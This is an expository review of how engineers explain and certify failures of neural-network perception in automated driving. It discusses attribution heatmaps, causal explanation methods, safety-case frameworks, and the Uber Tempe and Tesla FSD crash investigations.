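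The researchers used six networks for tasks such as judging a driver's gaze, steering, and locating cars. To create failures with known causes, they took images that a network had handled correctly and added one of nine causes of failure: noise, blur, darkness, wrong scaling, a hand, a mask, sunglasses, eyeglasses or an unfamiliar object. They mixed the resulting failures with others from the same network on unaltered images.

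They then compared 99 ways of clustering the failures. Of these, 18 described each image by a heatmap from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons at each layer. Another 72 used an image network trained on everyday photographs, and in half of these the network was trained further on the test images. The other nine used an autoencoder.

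A cluster's purity is the share of its images that have its most common injected cause. The researchers counted a cause as covered if it accounted for at least 90% of the images in at least one cluster. The table shows averages over the six networks for methods that used the same clustering algorithm.

| Description of the images | Purity | Causes covered |
|---|---|---|
| General network (ResNet-50) | 94.9% | 93.3% |
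| General network (Inception-V3) | 90.7% | 100.0% |
| Heatmap of an inner layer | 63.1% | 76.7% |
| Heatmap of the input image | 60.4% | 65.0% |
| Autoencoder | 62.9% | 54.6% |
| General network (VGG-16), further trained | 40.4% | 16.7% |

The purity of 94.9% was the best of all 99 methods. The worst method, which used a further-trained network and a different clustering algorithm, reached 25.1% and covered none of the causes. For four of the six networks, the failures came from five groups of equal size, so random clusters would have a purity of a little over 20%. The heatmap methods ranged from 42.8% to 63.1%, which is better than chance but well below the best.

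Attaoui and colleagues think heatmaps did poorly because they cannot capture causes that affect every pixel, such as noise, blur and darkness. Clustering by heatmap groups images in which the same regions influenced the output, so two blurred faces may end up in different clusters if a shadow falls on the mouth in one and on the eyes in the other.

This explanation is plausible, but the paper's own results show that "cannot" is too strong. For both the gaze network and the car-locating network, all four injected causes affected the whole image, yet the best heatmap method covered all four. Noise and darkness probably change which regions influence the output, perhaps in a characteristic way. Fog might do the same, but that needs testing.

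Heatmaps also did better on failures that nobody had injected. For three networks, the researchers could infer likely causes from the simulator's settings, such as a gaze direction on the border between two classes. On these failures, a heatmap method had the highest purity, at 92%, and covered 91% of the causes. The best method based on a general network had a purity of 87% but covered every cause.

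Coverage was also lower for rare causes, which matters for safety because a rare cause may be the most dangerous one. With the general network VGG-16, coverage fell from 100% for common causes to 85% for causes that each accounted for fewer than about 18% of the failing images.

None of the failures in this study was a missed pedestrian. Even a pure cluster does not prove a cause. The images in a cluster shared a cause here because the researchers had put it there, but a cluster of images from road recordings may share both fog and dusk, and the engineer could name the wrong one as the cause.

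### An impossibility theorem

Tests on particular networks leave open whether a better attribution method would succeed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on all attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the network's output is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature gets the share it would get from its own function alone.

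A one-feature example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a detector's score depends only on the brightness of a pedestrian's coat, which is 40 in the image, and the baseline consists of five equally common brightness values. With only one feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, which is the score at 40 minus the average score over the five baseline values.

| Network | 20 | 40 | 60 | 120 | 200 | Average | Attribution |
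|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.50 | −0.16 |
| B | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.50 | −0.16 |
| C | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.50 | −0.16 |
| D | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0 |

A slightly brighter coat would raise the score in network A, lower it in B and make no difference in C, yet all three have the same attribution. Network D responds to a slightly brighter coat exactly as A does, but its attribution is zero. The attribution depends on scores for images far from the actual one, but the engineer wants to know how small changes to the actual image affect the score.

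The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around its actual value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the engineer is asking about, such as 120 and 200 here. It also assumes that the set of possible networks is rich enough to combine the behaviour in that range with different, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Now suppose the engineer has a rule that uses only the attribution to decide whether a network's score responds to small changes in the coat. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest probability of being right about any network that responds in a given way, and its specificity is the lowest probability for any network that does not respond. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

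specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If the rule recognises every responsive network with a probability of at least 90%, it cannot be guaranteed to recognise every unresponsive one with a probability above 10%. Ignoring the attribution and answering "responsive" at random nine times out of ten would give the same guarantees.

This result covers only the worst case. It does not show that attributions mislead for the network in the car, because training might rarely produce networks like B or D. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also examined how often attributions fail. They prove that, for a very simple family of functions, at least a quarter of the time the attribution's sign is wrong about whether the output is rising or falling.

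They also trained ten networks on each of several datasets, varied individual features, and compared the actual changes in output with the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Simpler methods such as plain gradients sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image test treated single pixels as features, but engineers look at whole regions of a heatmap. A single pixel rarely affects the output much, so the result is weak evidence of how well heatmaps identify important regions.

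*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions when the features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. It also gives a positive result for attributions to groups of features.

Despite the theorem, attributions are reliable for linear models, and plain gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. Dense fog is a large change, raising the coat's brightness from 40 to 185 in the earlier example. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network many times with different values of the feature. For fog, this amounts to running the injection experiment at several densities.

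### Sufficient pixels and explanations of absence

Some researchers try to repair heatmaps by starting from a definition of cause. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, treat a network as a causal model in which the pixels determine the output, and apply the Halpern-Pearl approach from the forest fire example. Relative to a chosen set of images, a group of pixels with certain values explains an output if it meets three conditions:

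- Giving the pixels these values produces the output in every image of the set.
- In every image of the set that has these values and this output, at least one of the pixels is part of a cause of the output, perhaps together with pixels outside the group.
- No smaller part of the group meets the first two conditions.

Real networks rarely meet such strict conditions, so Chockler and Halpern also define partial explanations, for which the first two conditions need to hold only with a certain probability. One image can have several explanations. For example, a cat's ears and nose may be enough for the label "cat", and so may its tail and hind paws.

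A missed pedestrian requires an explanation of absence, meaning an explanation of why the system reported no pedestrian. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which a classifier reports "no tumour" for a brain scan. Tumours are so rare that nearly every scan gets this output. A single arbitrary pixel could pass as an explanation, because almost any image with that pixel value is labelled "no tumour".

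They propose using only scans from patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and requiring probabilities very close to 1. The explanation would then have to include pixels from all the likely sites, with values that rule out a tumour there. In the woman's case, the engineer could restrict the set to images with a pedestrian at that spot. But the detector's output was wrong, unlike a "no tumour" result for a healthy patient, so the explanation would identify pixels that were enough to produce the error.

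Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that existing tools cannot compute such explanations. These tools rank pixels by importance and build an explanation from the top of the list, but a tumour could be anywhere in the brain, so no pixel ranks above the rest. If tumours show up light on a scan, a grid of dark patches too closely spaced for a tumour to fit between them would be enough to explain why a classifier found no tumour. This does not work for cats, which come in many colours, or for pedestrians, whose clothes vary at least as much.

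Chockler, Kelly and colleagues have since built a tool called ReX to explain ordinary outputs. It covers parts of an image, checks whether the classification stays the same, and uses the results to decide what to cover next. It ends with a small group of pixels that is enough to produce the same classification when all other pixels are replaced with a fixed masking value. On standard image collections, these groups averaged 3% to 5% of the image, smaller than those found by the other tools that need no access to the network's interior.

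This procedure would return nothing useful for a missed pedestrian. A detector normally reports no pedestrian in a completely masked image, so the smallest set of pixels sufficient for a miss is empty.

### Causes in the network and causes on the road

The two papers differ on whether pixels influence each other. Chockler and Halpern assume they do not, but say this is generally untrue in practice, because an image with a cat's ear in one place should have an eye below it. Chockler and colleagues defend the assumption as accurate. They argue that a classifier works on data, not on what the data represent, and that covering some pixels in a file leaves the others unchanged.

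Each position is correct for a different question. An engineer studying how the network responds to its input can change one pixel and leave the others alone, but a change on the road, such as the brighter coat, alters many pixels together.

Suppose the engineer tests the network by covering the parked van with a grey patch, and the woman's score stays at 0.34. If the van had not been there, however, the camera would have recorded the woman's legs, and the detector might have found her. The van could therefore have caused the miss even though its pixels get a share of zero.

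If the score instead rises when she covers the van, the network may have responded to the grey patch or to a pattern particular to that van.

Feature attributions thus support causal claims about a network only if the method changes the input or correctly predicts the effect of changing it. The claim then covers only the replacement that the method used. It extends to fog only if the replacement pixels show the scene as it would have looked without fog. The Shapley values for fog and coat would meet this requirement if the four images were realistic. But they would still be averages, and the engineer could answer her question directly from two of the images.

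The attributions in the snow study are less directly related to real driving, because they show what Yang and Bos's random forest used, and the detector may have used something else.

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that the whole field of explainable AI suffers from a lack of causal models. Karimi attributes researchers' disagreement about which explanations are right to their failure to specify the causal system they want to explain. The paper lists six questions, two each about the process that generated the data, the workings of the network, and a particular output. Karimi claims that an accurate causal model is necessary and sufficient to answer all six.

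The claim of necessity is weaker than it sounds because the proof assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. It follows almost immediately that a wrong model must get something wrong. Karimi describes the result as an ideal to approximate, like the best possible classifier in statistics. An engineer with only one question needs much less. For example, she can measure the average effect of injected fog on misses using paired images, without a complete model of the network or the street.

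Karimi also concedes that heatmaps and other correlation-based explanations may be enough for spotting patterns, biases or anomalies when nobody intends to intervene. He presents an objection to the kind of causal model he recommends. People explain events in terms of objects and forces, and naturally ask what would have happened if an object had not been there, but such questions are hard to express in a model with a fixed list of variables.

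The engineer's question about the van is of this kind. A heatmap that is bright along the van's edge gives her a reason to ask it. She can answer it by removing the van in a simulated rerun and checking whether the detector finds the woman once her legs are visible.

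## What a safety case asks of an explanation

The engineer's findings about the fog, the coat and the van matter to the safety case only if they support the claim that the detector fails rarely enough. Safety researchers disagree about whether supporting that claim requires knowing the causes of failures or only having reliable failure rates for each set of conditions.

### From training data to an unsafe action

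Burton adapts an older model of computer faults by Avizienis and colleagues, in which a fault leads to an error and an error to a failure. For a trained network, the chain has four steps:

1. Development leaves a gap. For example, the training images include few pedestrians in fog, or the network's architecture is unsuited to the task.
2. The trained network therefore has an insufficiency.
3. On the road, a triggering condition exposes it, and the network's output is wrong.
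4. The software that processes this output does not compensate for the error, and the system acts unsafely.

This chain starts earlier than the one in ISO 21448, and it separates network errors from system failures. A missed detection in one frame is a network error. It becomes a system failure only if no other mechanism, such as tracking over several frames or comparison with radar, compensates for it.

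Engineers can break the chain at several points, and Burton sorts the evidence for a safety case accordingly.

| Category | What engineers show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | How often the system fails in representative tests | Pedestrians missed per 1,000 encounters |
| Insufficiencies of the model | How the network behaves in particular respects | Miss rate by fog density, length of runs of misses |
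| Measures during operation | What share of the network's errors they catch | Comparison with radar |
| Measures during design | Whether a change reduces the insufficiencies | A better balance of training images |

Burton does not expect direct measurement to be enough, because low failure rates are hard to measure. Suppose the safety case allows one failure in 100,000 encounters. Testers would then need about 300,000 independent, representative encounters without a failure to support that figure with 95% confidence.

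The other categories make the estimate more credible. If the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a comparison with radar catches 90% of those misses, one pedestrian in 10,000 is still missed. This 90% is called diagnostic coverage, and Burton wants engineers to argue for it separately for each class of error. A radar check may catch nearly all the pedestrians that a camera misses in fog but few of those hidden behind a van, since the van can block the radar too. An engineer who misidentifies the cause of the misses may therefore apply the wrong coverage.

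### Why heatmaps are supporting evidence

Burton places heatmaps in the category on insufficiencies, among what he calls introspective measures. These also include analyses of a network's feature maps and measures of how much of the network a set of tests exercises. He considers them a complement to other analyses because they do not necessarily measure a property that leads to errors. His example is using heatmaps to look for what the inputs on which the network failed have in common.

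This is because, in his argument, each piece of evidence yields a value that has to reach a validation target. The engineer then argues that a system which reaches all its targets probably meets the acceptance criterion, and she tries to keep this "leap of faith" small. She can set a target for the miss rate in fog and explain how it relates to the risk of a collision, but it is hard to do the same for a heatmap. Even if she measured how much of the heat falls on the pedestrian, she would still have to show that detectors with a higher share miss fewer people. If a heatmap prompts her to run a test, the test result belongs in the safety case rather than the heatmap.

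Burton wants engineers to understand how insufficiencies arise and lead to failures, but he expects them to work this out from engineering judgement and statistical correlations. He does not require all of this evidence to meet Pearl's standard.

Practitioners also had reservations about explainable AI. In interviews published in 2024, 15 experts who worked on both AI development and certification discussed whether it helps developers find faults and whether certification could include it. Those consulted on certification saw some use in it for spotting biases in a model, but found it difficult, if not impossible, to judge the quality of an explanation objectively. They doubted that explainable AI would solve the problems of certification soon, and placed more hope in formal verification, which can provide guarantees about a model, and in systems designed to make their decisions transparently.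 The interviews collected opinions and did not measure whether explanations have ever improved a safety case.

Interviews from 2025 covered obstacles to using explainable AI to comply with the European Union's AI Act. One difficulty with such a law is deciding which method satisfies which duty. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) turns the Act's explanation duties into a list of properties and scores methods against them. It also considers whether a method explains single outputs or the whole model, and whether it does so before or after the event.

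### Nineteen criteria for six kinds of explanation

For automated driving, *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses safety standards to derive 19 criteria for the evidence engineers need at seven stages, from identifying hazards to investigating incidents. It draws on ISO 21448, ISO 26262, ISO/PAS 8800 (which covers AI in road vehicles) and AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on assuring machine learning in autonomous systems.

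They then asked whether each of six classes of explanation method can produce the type of output each criterion requires, regardless of how well someone applies the method. A method gets two points if its output satisfies the criterion, one if it partly does, and none if it cannot. The table adds up the points for all 19 criteria.

| Class of method | Output | Points out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | A causal graph with an equation for each variable | 35 |
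| Causal tracing | The route by which an effect spreads | 25 |
| Counterfactual explanation | An altered input that changes the output | 17 |
| Chain-of-causation trace | A written reason that a driving system gives with its plan | 15 |
| SHAP | A ranked list of features | 14 |
| Grad-CAM | A heatmap | 7 |

Hazard identification shows how the scoring works. It has four criteria:

- The output contains a directed chain from an input condition to hazardous behaviour.
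- It gives the size of the effect as a number.
- It controls for confounding.
- It lists the triggering conditions.

A structural causal model gets two points for each, which makes eight. Counterfactual explanations get three, the most of any method that Priyadershi and colleagues class as non-causal. One of these points is for the directed chain, because a counterfactual shows one path at a time. SHAP gets none for it, because a ranked list has no arrows. The gap between the best causal and the best non-causal method is

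(8 − 3) / 8 = 62.5%

Priyadershi and colleagues call causal methods necessary at a stage if this gap is at least 30%. Data management and incident investigation also qualify, each with a gap of 50%. At the other four stages, causal methods have no advantage. For example, written traces and structural causal models both score four out of six for runtime monitoring. In two surveys of current practice in explainable AI for automated driving, however, structural causal models do not appear at any stage.

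The three verdicts are stable in that lowering any single score by one step leaves every gap above 30%. But the same people gave all the scores. Priyadershi and colleagues, who all work for the chip maker NVIDIA, acknowledge this and propose that two or three outside raters repeat the scoring. They promise to downgrade any verdict these raters contest.

More depends on how they read the standards. Where a standard requires "causal" evidence, they take this to mean interventions and counterfactuals in Pearl's sense. They concede that an engineer might read it as a well-reasoned account of how a failure happened, and that other readings would favour causal methods less. On Burton's looser view, for example, expert judgement backed by correlations might be enough. For hazard identification, they formalised the criteria for effect size and confounding themselves, from what the clauses imply,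 so half of the eight points depend on their reading.

The scoring is also based only on the form of an output, so a causal graph with the wrong arrows still gets full marks for containing a directed chain. Priyadershi and colleagues therefore describe the right form as necessary but not sufficient for compliance.

The list of methods also omits experiments such as the engineer's paired test with 1,000 pedestrians, presumably because they are not explanation methods. This omission is important because the test identifies the condition and measures the size of its effect, and its design rules out confounding. The test also supports at least the link from fog to misses. The rubric is therefore a good argument against using a ranking or a heatmap as proof of a cause, but a weaker argument for learning causal graphs from data.

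### What the graph overlooked

Priyadershi and colleagues tried three of the six methods on one NVIDIA driving system that plans a path from camera images. They took 1,996 recorded clips, as in the *Lost in Fog* experiment, and applied seven kinds of perturbation at several strengths to make 39 altered versions of each clip.

| Task | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find which perturbations change the planned path | Comparison with and without each perturbation | All 7 |
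| The same | Learned causal graph, significance level 0.01 | 3 of 7 |
| The same | Learned causal graph, significance level 0.05 | 4 of 7 |
| Rank the active perturbation among the top five features | SHAP | 52.9% of matched silent failures |
| Name the active perturbation from its consequences | Learned diagnosis | 30.4% correct |

They learned the graph with two standard search algorithms. One of these, the PC algorithm, starts by connecting every variable to every other. It then deletes the connection between two variables if a statistical test finds no significant dependence between them, either directly or with other variables held fixed. It deletes more connections when the significance level is stricter.

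At the strict significance level of 0.01, only brightness, darkness and noise had a path to the planned route. At the usual level of 0.05, fog did too. Motion blur, rain and a partly covered sensor still had no path at 0.10, although the simple comparison showed that each of them changed the route. Priyadershi and colleagues attribute this to the test, which had little evidence to detect these three perturbations because their effects were smaller and they were absent from at least 92% of the rows of data.

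An engineer who took a missing arrow in the graph to mean no effect would thus have wrongly ruled out rain as a cause. Repeating the analysis would not have revealed the mistake, because the graph had the same six connections in all ten random splits of the data.

Priyadershi and colleagues applied the perturbations themselves to copies of the same clips, as in the engineer's paired test. Their simple comparison is therefore better understood as experimental evidence, although they treat it as correlational evidence that can stand in for a weak causal model. The pilot experiment showed seven effects, and the graph search missed three or four of them in data from the same experiment.

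The SHAP result concerns silent failures, in which the endpoint of the planned path moved by more than 1 m but the system's written reason stayed the same. SHAP explained a second model, which predicted how far the path would deviate, rather than the driving system itself. That second model accounted for only about 12% of the variation in deviation. Whether 52.9% is a good result also depends on the number of features. With ten features, a random order would put the right one in the top five half the time. In one silent failure caused by altered brightness, SHAP ranked brightness eighth, below several features that described the shape of the path.

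The diagnosis result is the most relevant to the November road. SHAP had the strength of each perturbation among its inputs, so the true cause was one of the factors it could identify. After a real failure, nobody has that information, and an engineer has to infer the cause from its effects. Priyadershi and colleagues trained a model to do this, and it named the right perturbation 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% achieved by always guessing the most common one. They tested only one system and one approach to diagnosis, so others may do better, but this model was not accurate enough for an investigator to use.

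Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that their pilot does not validate the rubric. SHAP always returns a ranked list and the graph search always returns a graph, so the match between predicted and observed output types is only a sanity check.

### When failure rates are enough

Whether an engineer needs to know the causes of a failure depends on what she wants to decide. Suppose only fog and light affect her detector's miss rate, and the true rates are as follows.

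| | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 1% | 2% |
| Dusk | 4% | 6% |

In her recordings, 75% of the encounters in fog took place at dusk, compared with 10% of those in clear air. If she records fog but not light, she finds a miss rate of 5% in fog and 1.3% in clear air. She now considers three decisions.

| Decision | What she expects from the two recorded rates | What happens |
|---|---|---|
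| Stop driving in fog | 1.3% in the remaining traffic | 1.3% |
| Add a sensor that works in fog as the camera does in clear air | 1.3% in former fog encounters | 3.25% |
| Operate in a region where 10% of fog encounters are at dusk | 5% in fog | 2.4% |

The ban works as expected, but the sensor helps less than expected because most foggy encounters still happen at dusk, when the detector does poorly even without fog. In the new region, fog appears more than twice as dangerous as it is.

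If she had also recorded the light, she could have used the four failure rates to predict each result correctly in this example, without a causal graph. But she would still have needed a reason to think that light mattered. She would also have had to assume that the four rates stay the same in the new region and after she fits the sensor, which is a causal assumption. She also cannot record every condition, because ten conditions with two states each produce 1,024 combinations, many of them with hardly any pedestrians.

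Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, analyse where the uncertainty in safety cases for autonomous systems comes from. They expect that combining extensions to conventional methods will close only some of the gap between autonomous systems and ordinary safety-critical systems.

*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes writing down the causal assumptions in a model of the environment, the context and the system's internal condition. The model combines causal dependencies with probabilities and fixed rules, and defines the circumstances in which the system can operate safely. Engineers could use it to trace hazards, derive requirements and monitor the system in operation.

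Such a model could extend the graph of time of day, fog and light to include the pedestrian's contrast, the detector's score for her and the car's braking. An assessor could then challenge a particular arrow in the graph. This is useful because, as a post from the University of York explains, a model can predict well without representing the causal relationships and operating limits on which a safety claim depends. The driving examples that Zou and colleagues use to illustrate their method can show how to express the assumptions, but somebody still has to test whether those assumptions are true.

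Other researchers expect explanations to contribute more directly. *Explainable AI* (2026), which deals mainly with scientific uses of machine learning, presents explainability as a possible route to certification. It suggests that causal discovery and saliency maps (a type of heatmap) can show whether a model relies on physically meaningful features or on spurious correlations. It also concedes that a perfect model would not need explaining, because it would never fail.

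Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps did not reliably reveal spurious signals that users had no reason to suspect, which conflicts with the hope that heatmaps will expose such correlations. The concession about perfect models also gives the opposite side little support, because testers cannot establish by measurement alone that a detector never fails.

The lack of an explanation can be a risk too. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies a hazard analysis in the style of ISO 26262 to a camera-based perception system. It lists a lack of explainability as a source of hazard, because developers who cannot debug a network may leave failure modes undiscovered, and a driver would not notice the malfunction in time. It also considers an attacker who exploits the lack of traceability to cause errors.

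Pavlitska and colleagues say that a lack of explainability is not directly hazardous. Their safety goal is that engineers can monitor and trace perception failures. Good logs of inputs, scores and software versions would do much to meet that goal, even without heatmaps.

### A list of safe conditions without proof of cause

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) built part of a safety case from conditions that people can understand, without showing that any of them causes a detector to miss objects. They ran a YOLOv5 detector on images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes. For each image, they recorded whether the detector had missed an object, along with the weather, the type of scene, the time of day and measures of image quality such as brightness and contrast.

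An algorithm then sorted 6,127 of these images into groups with similar conditions. Each group has a typical example, the prototype, and every image belongs to a group to a certain degree:

membership = 1 / (1 + distance² / σ²)

Here "distance" is how far the image's conditions are from the prototype, and σ² measures the group's spread. Membership is 1 at the prototype and one half at a distance of σ. Sets with gradual membership are called fuzzy. For each group, the algorithm also learned a rule that predicts from the image's conditions whether the detector will miss something.

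The algorithm found ten groups and linked eight of them to reliable detection. The two unreliable groups both showed city streets, one in very dark images on clear nights and the other in daytime images under an overcast sky with particular values of brightness and contrast. Salvi and colleagues wrote an operating domain that permits driving only in the conditions of the eight reliable groups. The permitted weather is clear, snowy, overcast or partly cloudy, and the permitted times include dusk. Fog is not on the list, so the domain would have ruled out driving the test car on the November road. But its absence from the list is not evidence that fog causes misses.

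Low contrast may well cause misses at night. The detector's poor performance on overcast days is harder to explain, and may simply reflect denser traffic in those images. This doesn't affect the exclusion, but if traffic is the cause, a developer who increased the contrast of the images might not reduce the misses.

Salvi and colleagues then estimated the risk of hitting a stopped car ahead, using three factors:

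- They put the rate of misses in the permitted groups at 0.23 per frame.
- They assumed a stopped car every 500 m. At 40 km/h and ten frames per second, this gives a rate of 0.0022 per frame.
- They assumed that every such miss leads to a crash, a probability of 1.

The product is about 0.0005 per frame, or one crash every 2.2 km. That rate is unacceptable, but the last assumption is very cautious. In the scenario, the tracking software loses a car only after nine consecutive misses, and a crash follows only after five more. If misses in successive frames were independent, 14 in a row would have a probability of about 1 in 770 million. They are not, so the true figure lies somewhere in this very wide range. An engineer can narrow it by measuring on video how long runs of misses last, without knowing what causes them.

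Salvi and colleagues did not set an acceptable limit and left that judgement to a safety expert. Their study therefore shows how to assemble such an argument but does not establish that this detector is safe.

The learned rules also served as a monitor that warns during driving when the detector is likely to miss something. The abstract claims that this monitor increased safety more than competing monitors did, but the published results show the opposite. The table compares the monitor with one that raised alarms at random.

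| | Fuzzy monitor | Random alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images with a missed object that it flagged | 4% | 51% |
| False alarms, as a share of all images | 1.4% | 24% |

The fuzzy monitor rarely interrupted the car unnecessarily, mainly because it rarely raised an alarm. A second test counted only misses that could lead to hitting a stopped car. The results imply about a dozen such misses, and the monitor flagged none. Salvi and colleagues argue that the monitor had little to add because the operating domain had already removed most of the danger. Yet the detector missed at least one object in about 41% of the test images.

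Conditions that describe a whole image may give too little information about a single object. The monitor's inputs include the weather, scene, time of day and image quality, but not whether a parked van hides somebody's legs.

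## Investigations of failures on the road

Priyadershi and colleagues count incident investigation among the stages that need causal methods. Investigators have to work backwards from a crash, usually with recorded data, interviews and calculations. In the United States, two agencies investigate crashes involving automated driving. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) makes recommendations, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and can order recalls.

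### The pedestrian in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had radar, lidar and cameras. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to intervene if necessary. According to the NTSB, it was 9:58 p.m., and the road was dry and lit by street lamps.

Despite the darkness, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 m away. At the car's speed of about 44 mph (20 m/s), hard braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it within 30 m. The table shows how the software interpreted the detection, as reported in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

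| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

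Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. Without them it could not calculate her speed, so it usually treated her as stationary. When the label stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

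At 1.5 seconds before the impact, the software classed her as a stationary obstacle and planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, it had detected that she was moving into the car's path, but Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response, to avoid reacting to false alarms. According to *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Uber's developers had also disabled emergency steering and braking because these behaved erratically. The car warned its operator only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

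Herzberg's case is therefore a misdetection but not a miss, so an investigator who searched the log only for undetected pedestrians would not have found it.

### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing factors at Uber: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against the complacency that automation encourages. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle tests. The changing labels appear among the NTSB's findings but not in its statement of probable cause.

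The NTSB's "probable cause" is a judgment, not a calculated probability like Pearl's probability of necessity. Several factors pass the but-for test. An attentive operator could probably have prevented the death, and so could software that kept track of Herzberg's movement. Because the test doesn't rank these factors, the NTSB had to decide which to put first, and it chose the failure of the safeguard on which Uber relied.

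Uber had weakened that safeguard less than five months earlier by going from two operators per car to one, as Fortune (2019) reported. The test unit also had no formal safety plan. An engineer repairing the perception software will learn more from the findings about the labels than from the probable cause.

### Replaying the recording

The log contains the labels, predicted paths and times, and a camera inside the car recorded the operator looking down. The NTSB had to infer that the changing labels delayed the response, but the inference is safe because the software's rule for discarding old positions explains why it did not predict the pedestrian's path. It is less clear why the labels changed. The bicycle beside her and the darkness may both have contributed, and their effects cannot be separated using the log alone.

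Investigators can test some explanations by replay, which means feeding the recorded sensor data back into the software. They should first run the unmodified software several times to check that it fails as it did on the road, since small differences in timing can change the result. They then change part of the software and run it again.

A replay is valid only until the changed software acts differently from the original. If it brakes earlier, the real car would have slowed down, but the recording still shows the car approaching the pedestrian at the old speed. From then on, investigators have to calculate or simulate what would have happened.

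Uber ran the recorded data through its revised software and told the NTSB that this version would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. The car was about 80 m away at that point, so it could easily have stopped. Replay works well here because the recording covers everything up to the first braking, although Uber carried out the test itself.

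Volvo tested a different change by simulating the crash with the car's factory-fitted emergency braking turned on. That system was switched off whenever Uber's software drove. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. To the extent that the simulated sensors behave like real ones, this supports the conclusion that switching off the braking system was a cause of her death. Neither test repeated the crossing in daylight, so neither measured the effect of darkness.

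### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA is investigating Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla driver-assistance system that relies on cameras and requires the driver to supervise it. The agency opened the case in October 2024 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which covered four crashes and about 2.4 million vehicles. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

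In March 2026, NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. Its notice, again titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers nine crashes and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and says the agency will analyze six more incidents that may be related. In July, the agency sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which still refers to an "alleged defect", with a reply due by 12 August. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes the investigation as still running in October.

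The alleged defect is narrower than "FSD crashes in fog". Tesla's software includes a degradation detection system, which should notice when the cameras can no longer see properly and warn the driver. NHTSA suspects that this system fails to notice or warns too late. Its account of the crashes has four links, and it makes a different claim about each:

1. Conditions such as glare and airborne dust impaired the cameras. NHTSA states this as a fact about the crashes it has reviewed.
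2. The system did not detect these conditions, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA states this too.
3. FSD lost the vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA reports this for further crashes that it found in Tesla's responses, but does not claim that FSD would have detected the vehicle in clear air.
4. The driver did not intervene in time. NHTSA says only that drivers "may have been unaware" of the problem.

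The agency therefore treats poor visibility as a cause of impaired cameras, but has not established that it caused each crash. It may not need to, because if visibility was too poor for the cameras and the driver got no useful warning, the warning system was inadequate, even if FSD would also have missed the vehicle on a clear day.

NHTSA's notices report no replay of these crashes. In the July letter, the agency asks Tesla for vehicle logs, video, the time between the last alert and the crash, and simulated recreations of what the driver's screen would have displayed. A recreation can show whether FSD had detected the vehicle ahead, but not whether it would have done so without the glare. The agency also asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, which comes closer to addressing the effect of glare.

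### Nine crashes are not a failure rate

The nine crashes do not show how much more often FSD fails in poor visibility, because NHTSA selected them for their poor visibility. To calculate a rate, the agency would also need the distance driven with FSD in such conditions. The number of vehicles is no substitute, since some owners rarely use FSD and others never drive in fog.

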